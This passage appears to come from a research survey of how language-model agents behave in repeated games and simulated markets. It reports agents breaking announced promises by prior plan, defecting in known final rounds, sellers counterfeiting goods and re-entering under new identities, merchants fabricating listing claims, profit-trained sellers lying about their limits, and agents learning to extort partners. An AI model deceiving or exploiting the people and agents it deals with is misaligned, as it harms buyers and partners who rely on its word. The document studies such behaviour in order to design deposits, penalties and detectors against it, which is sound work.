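These figures are poor evidence of calculated betrayal. Two copies of GPT-4o identified the promises and compared each with the player's next orders, counting a failure to act as a breach. In a check on 50 messages, different versions of the judge agreed only moderately. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But they also found that models often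 write invalid support orders, so some of the broken support promises are probably mistakes.

To tell whether agents broke their word by plan or by mistake, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked them for their plans first. In each of ten rounds, five agents privately wrote down what they intended to do and say, then made public announcements, and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Where broken announcements were most common, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. These breaches were clearly not slips, though a written plan may not reflect what actually drives a model's choice.

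The broken announcements were mostly not reputation milking either, because many began in the first round, before anyone had built up any trust. In the diner's dilemma, where a group splits the bill and each agent is tempted to order the expensive meal, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of its announcements in groups of its own copies, but this was harmless because it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. When it was alone among four Claude agents, it acted as if their announcements were binding before they had earned its trust. It earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62.

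GPT-5.2 did break its word more often over time in one game, the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless at least one agent gives up some of its payoff. It broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and 33% to 38% by the fifth. Only 4.5% of its breaches in this game appeared in its private plans, so it seems to have drifted into exploiting the other agents. Shi and colleagues think it learned to free-ride as the others showed they were willing to volunteer.

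### Betrayal in the last round

The clearest examples of models that cooperate for a long time and then defect come from games with a known end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round social dilemmas where the prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often four of the models, all since superseded, cooperated in these dilemmas:

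| | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99–100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine. The wording of the Gemini 3 models' reasoning changed at the same point, from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". Affonso compares this with game-theoretic models in which a player builds a reputation for cooperation to exploit it at the end.

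The Claude models' decline probably has a different cause. These models played against fixed strategies, some of which defected, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated but 5% after an opponent defected. Retaliation could therefore explain most of the fall to 57%. The newer and larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though a drop to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

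When they knew which round would be the last, most models in ALIGN almost never helped in any round, but Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether only in the final one. This makes it a more dangerous partner than an agent that defects from the start, because other agents have nine rounds to learn to rely on it.

A change of vocabulary in round ten does not reveal whether the model had been planning to defect since round one. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, looked at the reasoning along the way. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and then defected. Claude Opus 4.5 scored its written reasoning from 0 to 100:

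| | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 34 | 63 | 94 |
| Concern for the partner or the pair | 88 | 71 | 28 |
| Strength of commitments in its messages | 79 | 55 | 22 |

The model's motives seem to have shifted gradually, well before its behaviour changed. Its messages stayed friendly but became vaguer about what it would do at the end. The evidence comes from a single game scored by another model, so it shows that such a shift can happen but not how common it is.

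Cooperation also fades in two other papers. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that an agent's concern for others declines as fewer rounds remain, until it makes the purely selfish choice in the last one. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among three agents collapses towards the end of ten rounds, but they all start defecting at the same time. When agents stop cooperating together, nobody's trust is exploited, so a falling cooperation rate alone doesn't show betrayal.

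Deliberate planning across rounds is easiest to find in a model that researchers trained to be antisocial. In *Social Priors* (2026), five agents share a fishery and agree to catch 10 tons each. The antisocial agent reasoned that it could easily explain away a larger catch, took 30 tons in the first month, and promised to keep to the limit the next month. One such agent was enough to break the group's cooperation. But it broke the limit from the start and used excuses to keep the others' trust, rather than first earning that trust by keeping its word.

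In experiments so far, models have planned lies within a round and stopped cooperating as the end approached, but there is no evidence that they planned in the first round to betray a partner in the tenth. Experimenters could test for such plans by asking models in round one what they intend to do in round ten, and by running the same game without a known end.

Partners can also look at incentives directly. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector for lies in Diplomacy that estimates how attractive an offer looks to the recipient, how much the recipient would lose if the proposer broke its word, and how much the proposer would gain if the recipient went along. It combines these estimates with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages between people, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, compared with about 15% of those flagged by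 a prompted Llama 3.1 8B. Such a detector does not need a history of broken promises, so it could in principle catch a first betrayal, though language models may lie differently from the people in this test.

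## How seller agents game ratings, and whether deposits and fines stop them

A seller on an online marketplace knows what it is shipping, while the buyer finds out only after paying. Buyers can use ratings to warn later buyers about cheats, but a seller can time its cheating, as the learned deviator in Diplomacy did, or come back under a new name. A marketplace may respond by asking sellers for a deposit that they lose if a buyer proves they lied, or by changing how complaints affect ratings.

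*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated marketplace called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o (a model from 2024), traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each condition five times. The platform fixed the prices, so sellers chose only what to make, how many units to make, and what quality to advertise.

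| Quality made | Quality advertised | Price | Cost | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Low | Low | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Low | High | 8 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| High | Low | 3 | 4 | −1 | 9 |

After each purchase, the buyer gave the seller a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and everyone could see each seller's totals.

A seller could spend 18 on production each round, enough for four high-quality units, which earn 16 if sold honestly, or nine low-quality units, which earn 54 if sold as high quality. The researchers gave buyers ample money, and in every condition the buyers bought everything on offer. So no seller ever lost a sale because of a bad rating, although the researchers told sellers in the prompt that a better rating might attract more buyers.

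With these payoffs, a seller earns the most by cheating in every round. But in the market with ratings alone, only 45.8 of the 357 products sold per run were counterfeits, meaning low-quality goods advertised as high quality. The sellers earned an average of about 12 a round, less than they would have earned by honestly selling only high-quality goods. GPT-4o was not maximising its profit, so these results are weak evidence of how a more capable seller would behave.

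### Five weaknesses of ratings

During the game, Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers about five known weaknesses of rating systems. They put each question to all ten sellers in every round and kept the answers out of the sellers' memories. Each question offered one exploitative option and one that was honest or patient.

| Weakness | How a seller can use it | What the question asked | Exploitative answers |
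|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheat just before leaving, when ratings no longer matter | If this were the last round, would you switch to low quality? | 100% |
| Re-entry | Return under a new identity | If past fraud had earned you many bad reviews, would you reset your identity? | 63% |
| Initial window | Cheat before buyers have any record to go on | At the start of the market, would you sell low quality? | 43% |
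| Value imbalance | Build a rating on small sales, then cheat on large ones | Would you cut prices sharply to gain a high rating quickly? | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat before recent ratings become visible | Would you act dishonestly during the delay? | 16% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the sellers target weaknesses where cheating is hardest to punish. The sellers' answers fit that conclusion, but the questions were hypothetical and some did not match the market. Sellers could not cut prices, for example, because the platform set them. In the re-entry question, every seller read that it had a history of fraud, even if it had none.

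All of the sellers said they would sell low quality in a final round, but they acted quite differently in the runs with quality figures for each round. The ten sellers together made at least 13 high-quality units in every round of those runs, including the last. Low-quality production peaked at about 48 units in round one and then stayed between 10 and 13. However, the sellers' written reasoning about counterfeits turned more openly to deception in rounds eight to ten.

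Sellers re-entered an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. The amount of observed cheating is less certain, because the paper gives two different figures and does not explain the difference. It reports 131.6 counterfeit listings per run, 26% of the total, alongside the interviews, but only 45.8 in its comparison of markets with and without deposits.

The behavior of human sellers on eBay resembles exit cheating. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers receive more negative feedback just before they leave than over their lifetimes on the site. Lei and colleagues put the rise at 44%. Some of these sellers may have planned to exploit their reputations before leaving, but others may have stopped trying once their business was failing. After a seller's first negative rating, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking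 by 8%, and further negative ratings arrived 25% faster.

TruthMarketTwin lacks a pressure that Cabral and Hortacsu found on eBay, where sellers lost business after a bad rating. An earlier version of their study models how sellers respond to this pressure. In the model, sellers with poor records are more likely to leave, possibly to return under a new identity, while better sellers gain more from building up good feedback as buyers before they sell. The eBay data were broadly consistent with the model.

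### What a deposit changes

In the second version of the market, a seller could back a listing's quality claim with a deposit, called a "warrant". The deposit was 8 for a high-quality claim. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false.

A seller who sells a counterfeit with a deposit earns 6 if nobody challenges it and 6 − 8 = −2 if a challenge succeeds. A successful challenge turns the cheated buyer's loss of 4 into a gain of 3, so the buyer has good reason to challenge. If buyers challenge counterfeits with probability p, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8p per unit, which is less than the honest profit of 4 when p is above one quarter.

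That threshold, from Lei and colleagues, is based on the profit from a single unit. A seller with 18 to spend can make nine counterfeits but only four genuine high-quality goods, so its expected profit is 9(6 − 8p) from counterfeits and 16 from genuine goods. Honesty is then more profitable only if p is above about 0.53. p can still easily exceed that, because buyers see the true quality after the purchase and gain 7 from a successful challenge.

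Like the contracts in CoopEval, a deposit makes cheating unprofitable without relying on anyone's future behaviour. A seller that cheats loses the deposit in the same round, so it can't escape the loss by cheating in the last round, before ratings arrive, or under a new identity. However, the seller can still sell counterfeits without a deposit. Deposits therefore protect buyers only if buyers refuse products advertised as high quality without one.

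Lei and colleagues work out that, without deposits, such careful buyers would expect every high-quality claim to be false and buy only goods advertised as low quality, and each seller would earn 9 a round. With deposits, sellers could back genuine high-quality goods and earn 16, if the deposits did not use up their production budget. Honest sellers would then have a reason to offer deposits, because a deposit costs them nothing and makes their claims believable.

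The language-model buyers were less careful and bought everything, but the market with deposits still did much better:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Genuine high-quality products | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Counterfeits | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

In the researchers' accounts, the remaining 14 counterfeits earned their sellers 84 in total, exactly 6 each. The total would have been lower if any seller had lost a deposit. Either the sellers left deposits off their counterfeits, or buyers failed to challenge them, or the accounts omit the penalties. On these totals, cheating fell without any seller being penalised for a false claim. Sellers may have avoided cheating because they feared a challenge, but the prompts in this market also discussed honest and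 misleading claims at length, which could have changed the sellers' behaviour by itself. Testing a market that described deposits to sellers but never enforced them would help separate the two explanations.

Lei and colleagues interpret the sellers' written reasoning as evidence that deposits changed how sellers deliberated. With ratings alone, sellers wrote mostly about repairing damaged trust, and with deposits they wrote about quality and truthful marketing. This difference is unsurprising, since sellers that cheat less have less trust to repair, and the prompt mentioned truthful claims.

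### When sellers were under pressure

The researchers then posted a message about financial trouble in a channel where sellers could talk to one another. The table shows how many counterfeits the sellers sold per run.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors are cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
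| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Deposits nearly eliminated cheating in two of these cases but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest this is because a price war reduces the profit from honest sales. But the price-war message didn't change prices or costs in their market, so honesty was as profitable as before, and the sellers were responding to the wording. The price-war result is also uncertain because the counts varied so much between the five runs (by about 8 either way with deposits).

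More surprisingly, sellers who had the channel cheated little even with ratings alone. Counterfeits fell from 45.8 to fewer than 10, a bigger drop than deposits achieved without the channel. Talking may have encouraged honesty, or the messages about money may have made sellers more cautious. The experiment cannot separate these effects because no condition included the channel without a message about money. It is also unclear whether sellers in the comparison group could communicate, since the paper's main text says they could not and an appendix says they could.

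Deposits also have some support from outside this simulation. In an earlier experiment that Lei and colleagues built on, language-model sellers dealt with human buyers, and deposits reduced cheating and raised honest sellers' profits.

### A penalty that works from complaints alone

Deposits require someone to establish whether a claim was true. A platform often can't do this for claims such as "organic" or "clinically tested", and it sees only how many customers complain. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a rating penalty for this situation.

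They tested it on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded. Thirty merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues and revised them each round. The researchers showed each merchant only some of a product's true attributes and counted any added claim as fabricated if the full record did not support it.

Merchants under pressure to beat their rivals still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% when they were told to list only true attributes. When the same four models acted as shoppers, they chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

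The simplest penalty lowers a seller's rating in proportion to its complaints, but this has two faults. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so honest sellers lose business too. Customers also scrutinise trusted sellers less, so a highly rated seller receives fewer complaints for the same lie. Yang and colleagues correct for both with

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here r is the seller's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of its customers who complain. Only complaints above a threshold τ count toward the penalty, and c sets the penalty's overall strength. The number λ makes the penalty larger for sellers with higher ratings.

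In their market, about 5% of satisfied customers complained by mistake, and the penalty forgave complaint rates up to 7.5%. They set λ at 3.6. If 17.5% of a seller's customers complain, ten percentage points above the forgiven level, a seller with a rating of zero loses 0.1c and one with a perfect rating loses 0.46c. The penalty is 4.6 times as large for the perfect rating because misled customers are assumed to be 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect rating.

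The platform can use the sellers with the lowest complaint rates to estimate how often customers normally complain by mistake. This works only while nearly honest sellers remain the largest group, a strong assumption given that the merchants in the experiment fabricated most of the time. The platform cannot tell from complaints how much less customers scrutinise trusted sellers, so it has to assume a figure or find it through audits.

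Yang and colleagues compared their penalty with five alternatives. An honest seller kept 100% of its sales under their penalty, 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under three established rating methods. When they removed the forgiven level from their formula, the honest seller kept 89%. Their penalty also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models, mainly because low-rated liars sold less.

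However, the penalty alone did almost nothing to make merchants more honest. Fabrication fell only when the researchers added a note to the merchant's prompt after its rating dropped. The note said that a change in the merchant's last listing had caused its rating and sales to fall, and told it to reverse that change. A second version stayed in the prompt for the rest of the game and told the merchant not to repeat the change. With this second version, the fabrication rate fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama and by 17 to 34 points for the other two models.

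According to Yang and colleagues, this is self-interested honesty rather than obedience, because the note never mentions honesty and appears only after lying has hurt the merchant. A neutral note of the same length, added at the same moments, had no effect. But the effective note is still an instruction to undo the last change, and in a market where merchants keep adding false claims, that change will often be one. To rule out obedience, the researchers would have to give the same note to merchants whose ratings had not fallen.

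The operator of a marketplace doesn't write its sellers' prompts. It could send the note as a notification, but a seller's owner could ignore it or filter it out. The rating penalty is the only part of the design that the operator fully controls, and it reduced liars' sales without making them lie less.

A merchant might also try to stay just below the forgiven complaint rate. A merchant that calculated this perfectly would mislead only about 2% of buyers, or about 9% if just three in ten misled buyers complained. When the researchers told the models to try this, the models misled 24% to 35% of buyers and their ratings collapsed. The complaint-based method fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

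The merchants could only edit their listings, so none of them could escape a bad rating by opening a new account. If they could, a new account would remove the bad rating but would not recover a forfeited deposit.

### Experts whose customers cannot judge the work

Complaints are even less informative when customers don't know what they needed. A car owner whose brakes work after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheaper one would have fixed them. Erlei and Meub (2026) studied such a market with GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*.

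Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds. Each customer had a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the expert knew which. A minor treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while a major one cost 6 and solved both. The customer gained 10 if the expert solved the problem and nothing otherwise, and paid the expert's price either way. A customer could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

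An expert could cheat by giving the minor treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), by giving the major treatment for a small one, or by charging for the major treatment after giving the minor one. In the "reputation" condition, customers could recognise an expert they had used before but saw nothing about how it had treated others, so this condition tests direct experience rather than public ratings.

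| Experts | Big problems undertreated: anonymous experts | Big problems undertreated: recognisable experts |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

The goal in the prompt mattered far more than whether customers could recognise the expert. Customers mostly chose by price and kept returning to experts that cheated them. Switching would have helped little when every expert was self-interested, because all four undertreated. Everyone also knew that the market would close after round 16, and in theory reputation has no effect on selfish experts when the end date is known.

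Erlei and Meub report that making experts recognisable changed customers' income in opposite directions depending on the prompt. Average income per round fell from 2.50 to 0.87 with self-interested experts and rose from 1.61 to 2.87 with experts given no goal. Reputation probably had little to do with these changes. Self-interested experts undertreated every big problem whether or not they were recognisable, so they solved only the small ones, which should have been half of the total. But the reported prices and incomes imply that they solved about 69% of problems when anonymous and 48% when recognisable, so the anonymous markets seem to have had a larger share of small problems. The figures for experts with no stated goal show a similar imbalance, so the undertreatment rates are safer evidence than the incomes.

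A liability rule worked better. It obliged experts to solve the customer's problem, so they could not undertreat. Erlei and Meub tested it only in markets that lasted a single round. Customers in these markets mostly avoided experts that were self-interested or had no stated goal, but every customer bought when the rule applied. The experts still charged for major treatments they had not given, but this only moved money from customers to experts and left no problem unsolved.

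Partial transparency was less reliable. When the rules stopped experts from charging for treatments they had not given, people in the earlier experiment achieved 34% of the possible gains from trade, up from 13% without that restriction. With anonymous GPT-5.1 experts that had no stated goal, the same restriction lowered the share from 47% to 9%. The experts still undertreated, and the customers did not work out from the prices which treatment an expert would profit from giving.

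### Sellers trained for profit

All the sellers so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. A company might instead train its sales agent to earn as much as possible. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied how such training affects honesty in bargaining over everyday goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a highest price it should pay, and the seller had a lowest price it should accept. The two exchanged messages and price offers for a few rounds.

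The untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from 2026, were already fairly dishonest. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale where 0 is an outright lie about the agent's limit, 1 is a misleading claim, 2 is silence and 4 is full openness. Agents given both limits, facing a partner given only its own, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Despite this dishonesty, sellers in this position obtained only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade, because they made concessions to buyers that opened with low offers.

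Training made deception more profitable. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, with its share of the gains from trade as the only reward. They tried two training methods:

| Change in trained sellers that knew both limits | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the gains from trade | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Deals reached, in percentage points | −13 | −28 |
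| Seller's average earnings, as a share of the gains from trade | +0.31 | +0.18 |

When sellers were trained with CISPO, the average price was slightly above the most that buyers should have paid, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. These sellers also drove away so many buyers that they gained less from training than sellers trained with GRPO. Training buyers the same way lowered their honesty scores by about 0.35.

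The honesty scores may partly measure greed rather than lying. In one example, from a model trained to play both roles, the seller wrote only that it wanted a fair price for both sides while asking for more than the buyer's limit. The judge gave it 0 for honesty, but gave the untrained model 2 for almost the same words with a lower price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that training changed the offers more than the language.

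Their agents had no ratings and no memory of earlier deals, so training never gave them a reason to protect their reputation. In a market where cheated buyers stayed away, the same training might reward honesty. It might also teach a seller to behave honestly until a sale was large enough to be worth cheating on. Training sellers with ratings and comparing their conduct in early and late rounds would show which they learn.

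## Extortion of partners that learn

The sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit dealt with buyers that did not learn. When partners do learn, an agent can profit by influencing what they learn. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered what are now called extortion strategies, which do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortioner makes cooperation slightly profitable for its partner and keeps most of the gain for itself. It coerces the partner by threatening to withhold cooperation unless the partner accepts this unequal split.

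### How an extortioner fixes the split

A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the payoff for mutual defection. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, define an extortioner as a player whose surplus is a fixed multiple of its partner's, whatever the partner does. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round.

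In the opening section's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player can enforce a multiple of 3 by cooperating with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never cooperating after its partner defects.

If the partner cooperates in a share x of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 5x/7 of them. Since cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, over a long game they average

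partner: 1 − x + 2(5x/7) = 1 + 3x/7

extortioner: 1 + 2x − 5x/7 = 1 + 9x/7.

The extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's for every x.

| Partner | Partner's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| Always cooperates | 1.43 | 2.29 |
| Is also an extortioner | 1 | 1 |

With a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner earns more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But two extortioners end up earning only 1 each, because each cooperates only 5/7 as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out.

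### Why a learner gives in

Each extra act of cooperation lowers the partner's payoff by 1, then raises it by 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, in the next round. A learner that follows only its own payoff therefore cooperates more and more, even though each step benefits the extortioner three times as much. The partner has some leverage, since if it defected, it would lose 0.43 a round and the extortioner would lose 1.29. It gives up this leverage if it adjusts only to its own payoff.

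*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) proves that a partner that keeps improving its own payoff against such a strategy ends up always cooperating, even when players discount the future. In the example, the extortioner can make up for discounting by raising its probability of cooperating after cooperation to 5/(7γ), where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds 1 when γ is below 5/7, so extortion by a multiple of 3 is then impossible.

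People can learn to give in too, but slowly. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) had 32 students play 500 rounds against an extortioner with a multiple of 3. The students, who knew they were playing against a computer, cooperated 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 2.94 and the students 1.70, in a game where mutual cooperation gave each player 3. A generous program averaged 2.26 against another 32 students. In an earlier experiment, with 60 rounds and players who did not know they faced a computer, generous programs scored higher than extortionate ones.

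Some language models do not give in to extortion. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models from 2024 and 2025 against fixed extortionate and generous strategies for 30 rounds. Against extortioners, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection. Qwen3-8B often calculated the expected payoff of a single round, in which defecting always looks better, and so overlooked the gain from cooperating over many rounds. When reminded to consider the whole game, it cooperated more steadily with generous partners, but its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed.

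The two models without a reasoning step, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were easier to exploit because they barely distinguished extortioners from generous partners. Llama even cooperated more often after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. The models' cooperation with extortioners did not come from learning that it led to higher payoffs, and they would have been vulnerable to a plain defector as well.

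### Agents that discover extortion by themselves

Opponent shaping is training an agent to influence how its partner learns. The partner is usually a "naive learner", which adjusts its strategy after each game as if the other player would never change. The shaper learns more slowly, from its total reward over many games in which the partner keeps adjusting. It can therefore learn to accept a small loss now when this changes the partner's strategy in a way that brings the shaper more reward later.

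In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built what they believe was the first learning algorithm to discover the kind of extortion Press and Dyson described. Each of their payoffs is 3 lower than the corresponding payoff in the opening section, so the table adds 3 to every score. LOLA, an earlier method, anticipates its opponent's next learning step.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
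|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Shaper and LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 |
| Two shapers | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Extortion was clearest when the partner could see the shaper's next strategy and calculate the best response to it. The shaper earned 2.29, about the same as the extortioner in the worked example, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured the shaper.

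The shaper treated the naive learner more harshly, copying its moves until it cooperated and then alternating between extorting it and simply defecting. The naive learner adjusted too slowly and ended up with a payoff of 0.86, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense cannot push a partner's payoff that low.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more efficient way to train such agents, which also learned to extort naive learners. In a two-player version of Clean Up, the trained agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to attack them less often. The naive partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples. A partner can therefore gain from being extorted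 if the alternative is no cooperation.

### Shaping a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a very small language model from 2024. Each agent gave its move as a single letter. Each training cycle ran five series in parallel, and each series consisted of five consecutive 20-round games. The naive learner saw only the previous round and updated after every game. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only at the end of the cycle.

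They tested three games in which one agent could gain at the other's expense:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0.
- **Chicken.** An agent that went straight got 3 from one that swerved, which got 1. Both got 2 if both swerved and −5 if they crashed.
- **Matching pennies.** One agent won a point from the other if their choices matched and lost a point if they differed.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The average payoffs per round were:

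| | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In chicken, two naive learners always ended up with one going straight and the other swerving, and which one went straight was random. The shaper reliably became the one that went straight. When Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiments with partners that started out either more or less cooperative, the shaper did about as well. A naive learner given a richer record of the current game did not gain the same advantage.

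In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96, more than extortion allows. Even the greediest extortioner has to leave its partner at least 1, which limits its own payoff to about 3.67. The shaper exceeded that limit because its partner kept cooperating while the shaper almost always defected. Perhaps the partner tried defecting too rarely by then to discover the benefit. A learner that explored more, or that reasoned about the payoffs, should not accept 0.10 when it can get 1 by defecting. The experiment shows that a small model's training can go badly wrong around a shaper, but it doesn't show that current models would be as easy to exploit.

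The same method can also help the partner. When the shaper received an extra reward for mutual cooperation, it taught a partner with ordinary payoffs to cooperate, and the partner's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

### Why extortion often fails to last

Extortioners do well against cooperators and badly against each other. Hilbe and colleagues show that extortioners and unconditional cooperators can coexist in a population with no other strategies. With an extortion multiple of 3 and the payoffs above, extortioners make up 40% of this population and everyone averages 1.77. But an agent that always defects would average 2.2 there, so defectors can take over.

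When Hilbe and colleagues simulated a wider range of strategies, extortioners were never the most common type in large populations. They helped break up groups of defectors but were then replaced by more cooperative strategies. Extortioners persisted only in very small populations, where beating one's partner matters more than earning a lot. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) likewise describes extortion as unstable once players can copy whoever does better.

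Extortion can last between two separate populations, since extortioners in the same population never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living in them. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts learned to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts had to change slowly because, once a partner always cooperates, an extortioner can earn 3 instead of 2.29 by always defecting, but the partner will then learn to stop cooperating. A company that deploys the same agent for months among customers' agents that keep learning would be in the hosts' position.

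A partner can also resist extortion by keeping its own strategy fixed. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) identifies *unbending* strategies among many well-known strategies. Against these, an extortioner earns less the more it demands. Suppose a partner always cooperates after the extortioner has cooperated, but only 30% of the time after it has defected. An extortioner with a multiple of 3 then gets 1.77. If it lowers the multiple to 1, which means copying its partner's last move, both players get 2. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that a strategy optimised by machine learning is unbending, so designers could give it to agents. An unbending strategy works only if the partner sticks to it and the extortioner adapts.

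Two learning agents that try to extort each other can end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to extort naive learners and then paired these agents with each other. Each agent's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more, so both began to cooperate. The agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, but in a group of only learning-aware agents, they never stopped defecting. In the mixed group, the naive learners gave them a reason to stop, because an agent has to cooperate sometimes to extort anyone.

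Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without a separate group of naive learners. They trained agents that could adjust to a partner within a single 100-round game, as language models can. Each agent played half its games against other learners and half against random fixed strategies. Adjusting to its partner helped an agent against the fixed strategies but also let other learners extort it. When the learners tried to extort each other, they again ended up cooperating, in ten repetitions of the experiment.

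This outcome depends on the game and the learning method. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, where each agent loses 100 in a crash, two LOLA agents kept driving straight and averaged −86. Two of Lu and colleagues' own shapers, which trained first against naive learners and then gradually switched to each other, averaged about zero, the payoff when both swerve.

### What a public record would add

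In all these experiments, the extortioner's partner had to keep playing with it. Suppose instead that some partners know its record and leave, and that each departure leaves the extortioner with 1 for that encounter. If a share z of partners leave and the rest always cooperate, it averages

2.29(1 − z) + z.

This falls to 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, when z is 2/9, so losing about 22% of its encounters cancels the extortioner's entire gain over honest cooperation. If it gets nothing when a partner leaves, losing 12.5% is enough. A greedier extortioner can lose a larger share before its gain disappears, but never more than a third if it gets 1 each time a partner leaves.

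Informed partners would have good reason to leave if cooperators were available elsewhere. An extortioner usually defects in the first round, so a cooperative partner gets 0, and after that the partner gets less than 2 a round on average. The partner would do better by leaving, even if it had to sit out a round with a payoff of 0 before finding a cooperator. But if every alternative is a defector or another extortioner, the partner should stay. As with ordinary defection, partner choice works against extortion only if the extortioner cannot easily replace the partners it loses.

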